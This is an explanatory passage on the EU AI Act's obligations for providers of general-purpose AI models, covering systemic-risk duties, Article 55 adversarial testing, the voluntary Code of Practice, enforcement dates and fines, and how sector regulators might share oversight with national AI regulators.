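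The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI models and AI systems. Many of its rules for systems depend on the system's intended purpose. The Act defines a general-purpose AI model partly as one that companies can integrate into a variety of downstream systems, and its rules for these models apply before anyone knows every purpose they will serve.

According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, all providers of general-purpose AI models must prepare technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks, and report incidents. A risk is systemic if it is specific to the most capable models, has a significant effect on the EU market and can spread at scale through the products built on those models.

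*Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised, state-of-the-art protocols, including by carrying out and documenting adversarial tests. The law therefore treats model-level testing as necessary for these risks, which makes sense if one fault can reach many products. However, a model that passes may still be unsafe in some of them.

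A provider that sells only a finished product still has these duties. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a provider who builds its model into its own system and offers that system to others has also placed the model on the market. A model used only for internal processes is exempt only if it has no systemic risk and those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.

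The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives providers a voluntary way to show that they meet their legal duties. Its safety and security chapter is for models with systemic risk, while its transparency and copyright chapters cover general-purpose models more widely. A provider that doesn't sign has the same duties but must show in another way that it meets them.

The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. Article 101 of the Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand access to a model to evaluate it, and fine a provider who refuses.

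Sector regulators still have to judge the products. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a maritime authority that oversees voyage-planning AI but has neither the powers nor the staff to deal with risks outside shipping. They suggest that national AI regulators deal with a model's general risks and share what they know about its faults. The maritime authority could then assess how each fault would affect a ship.
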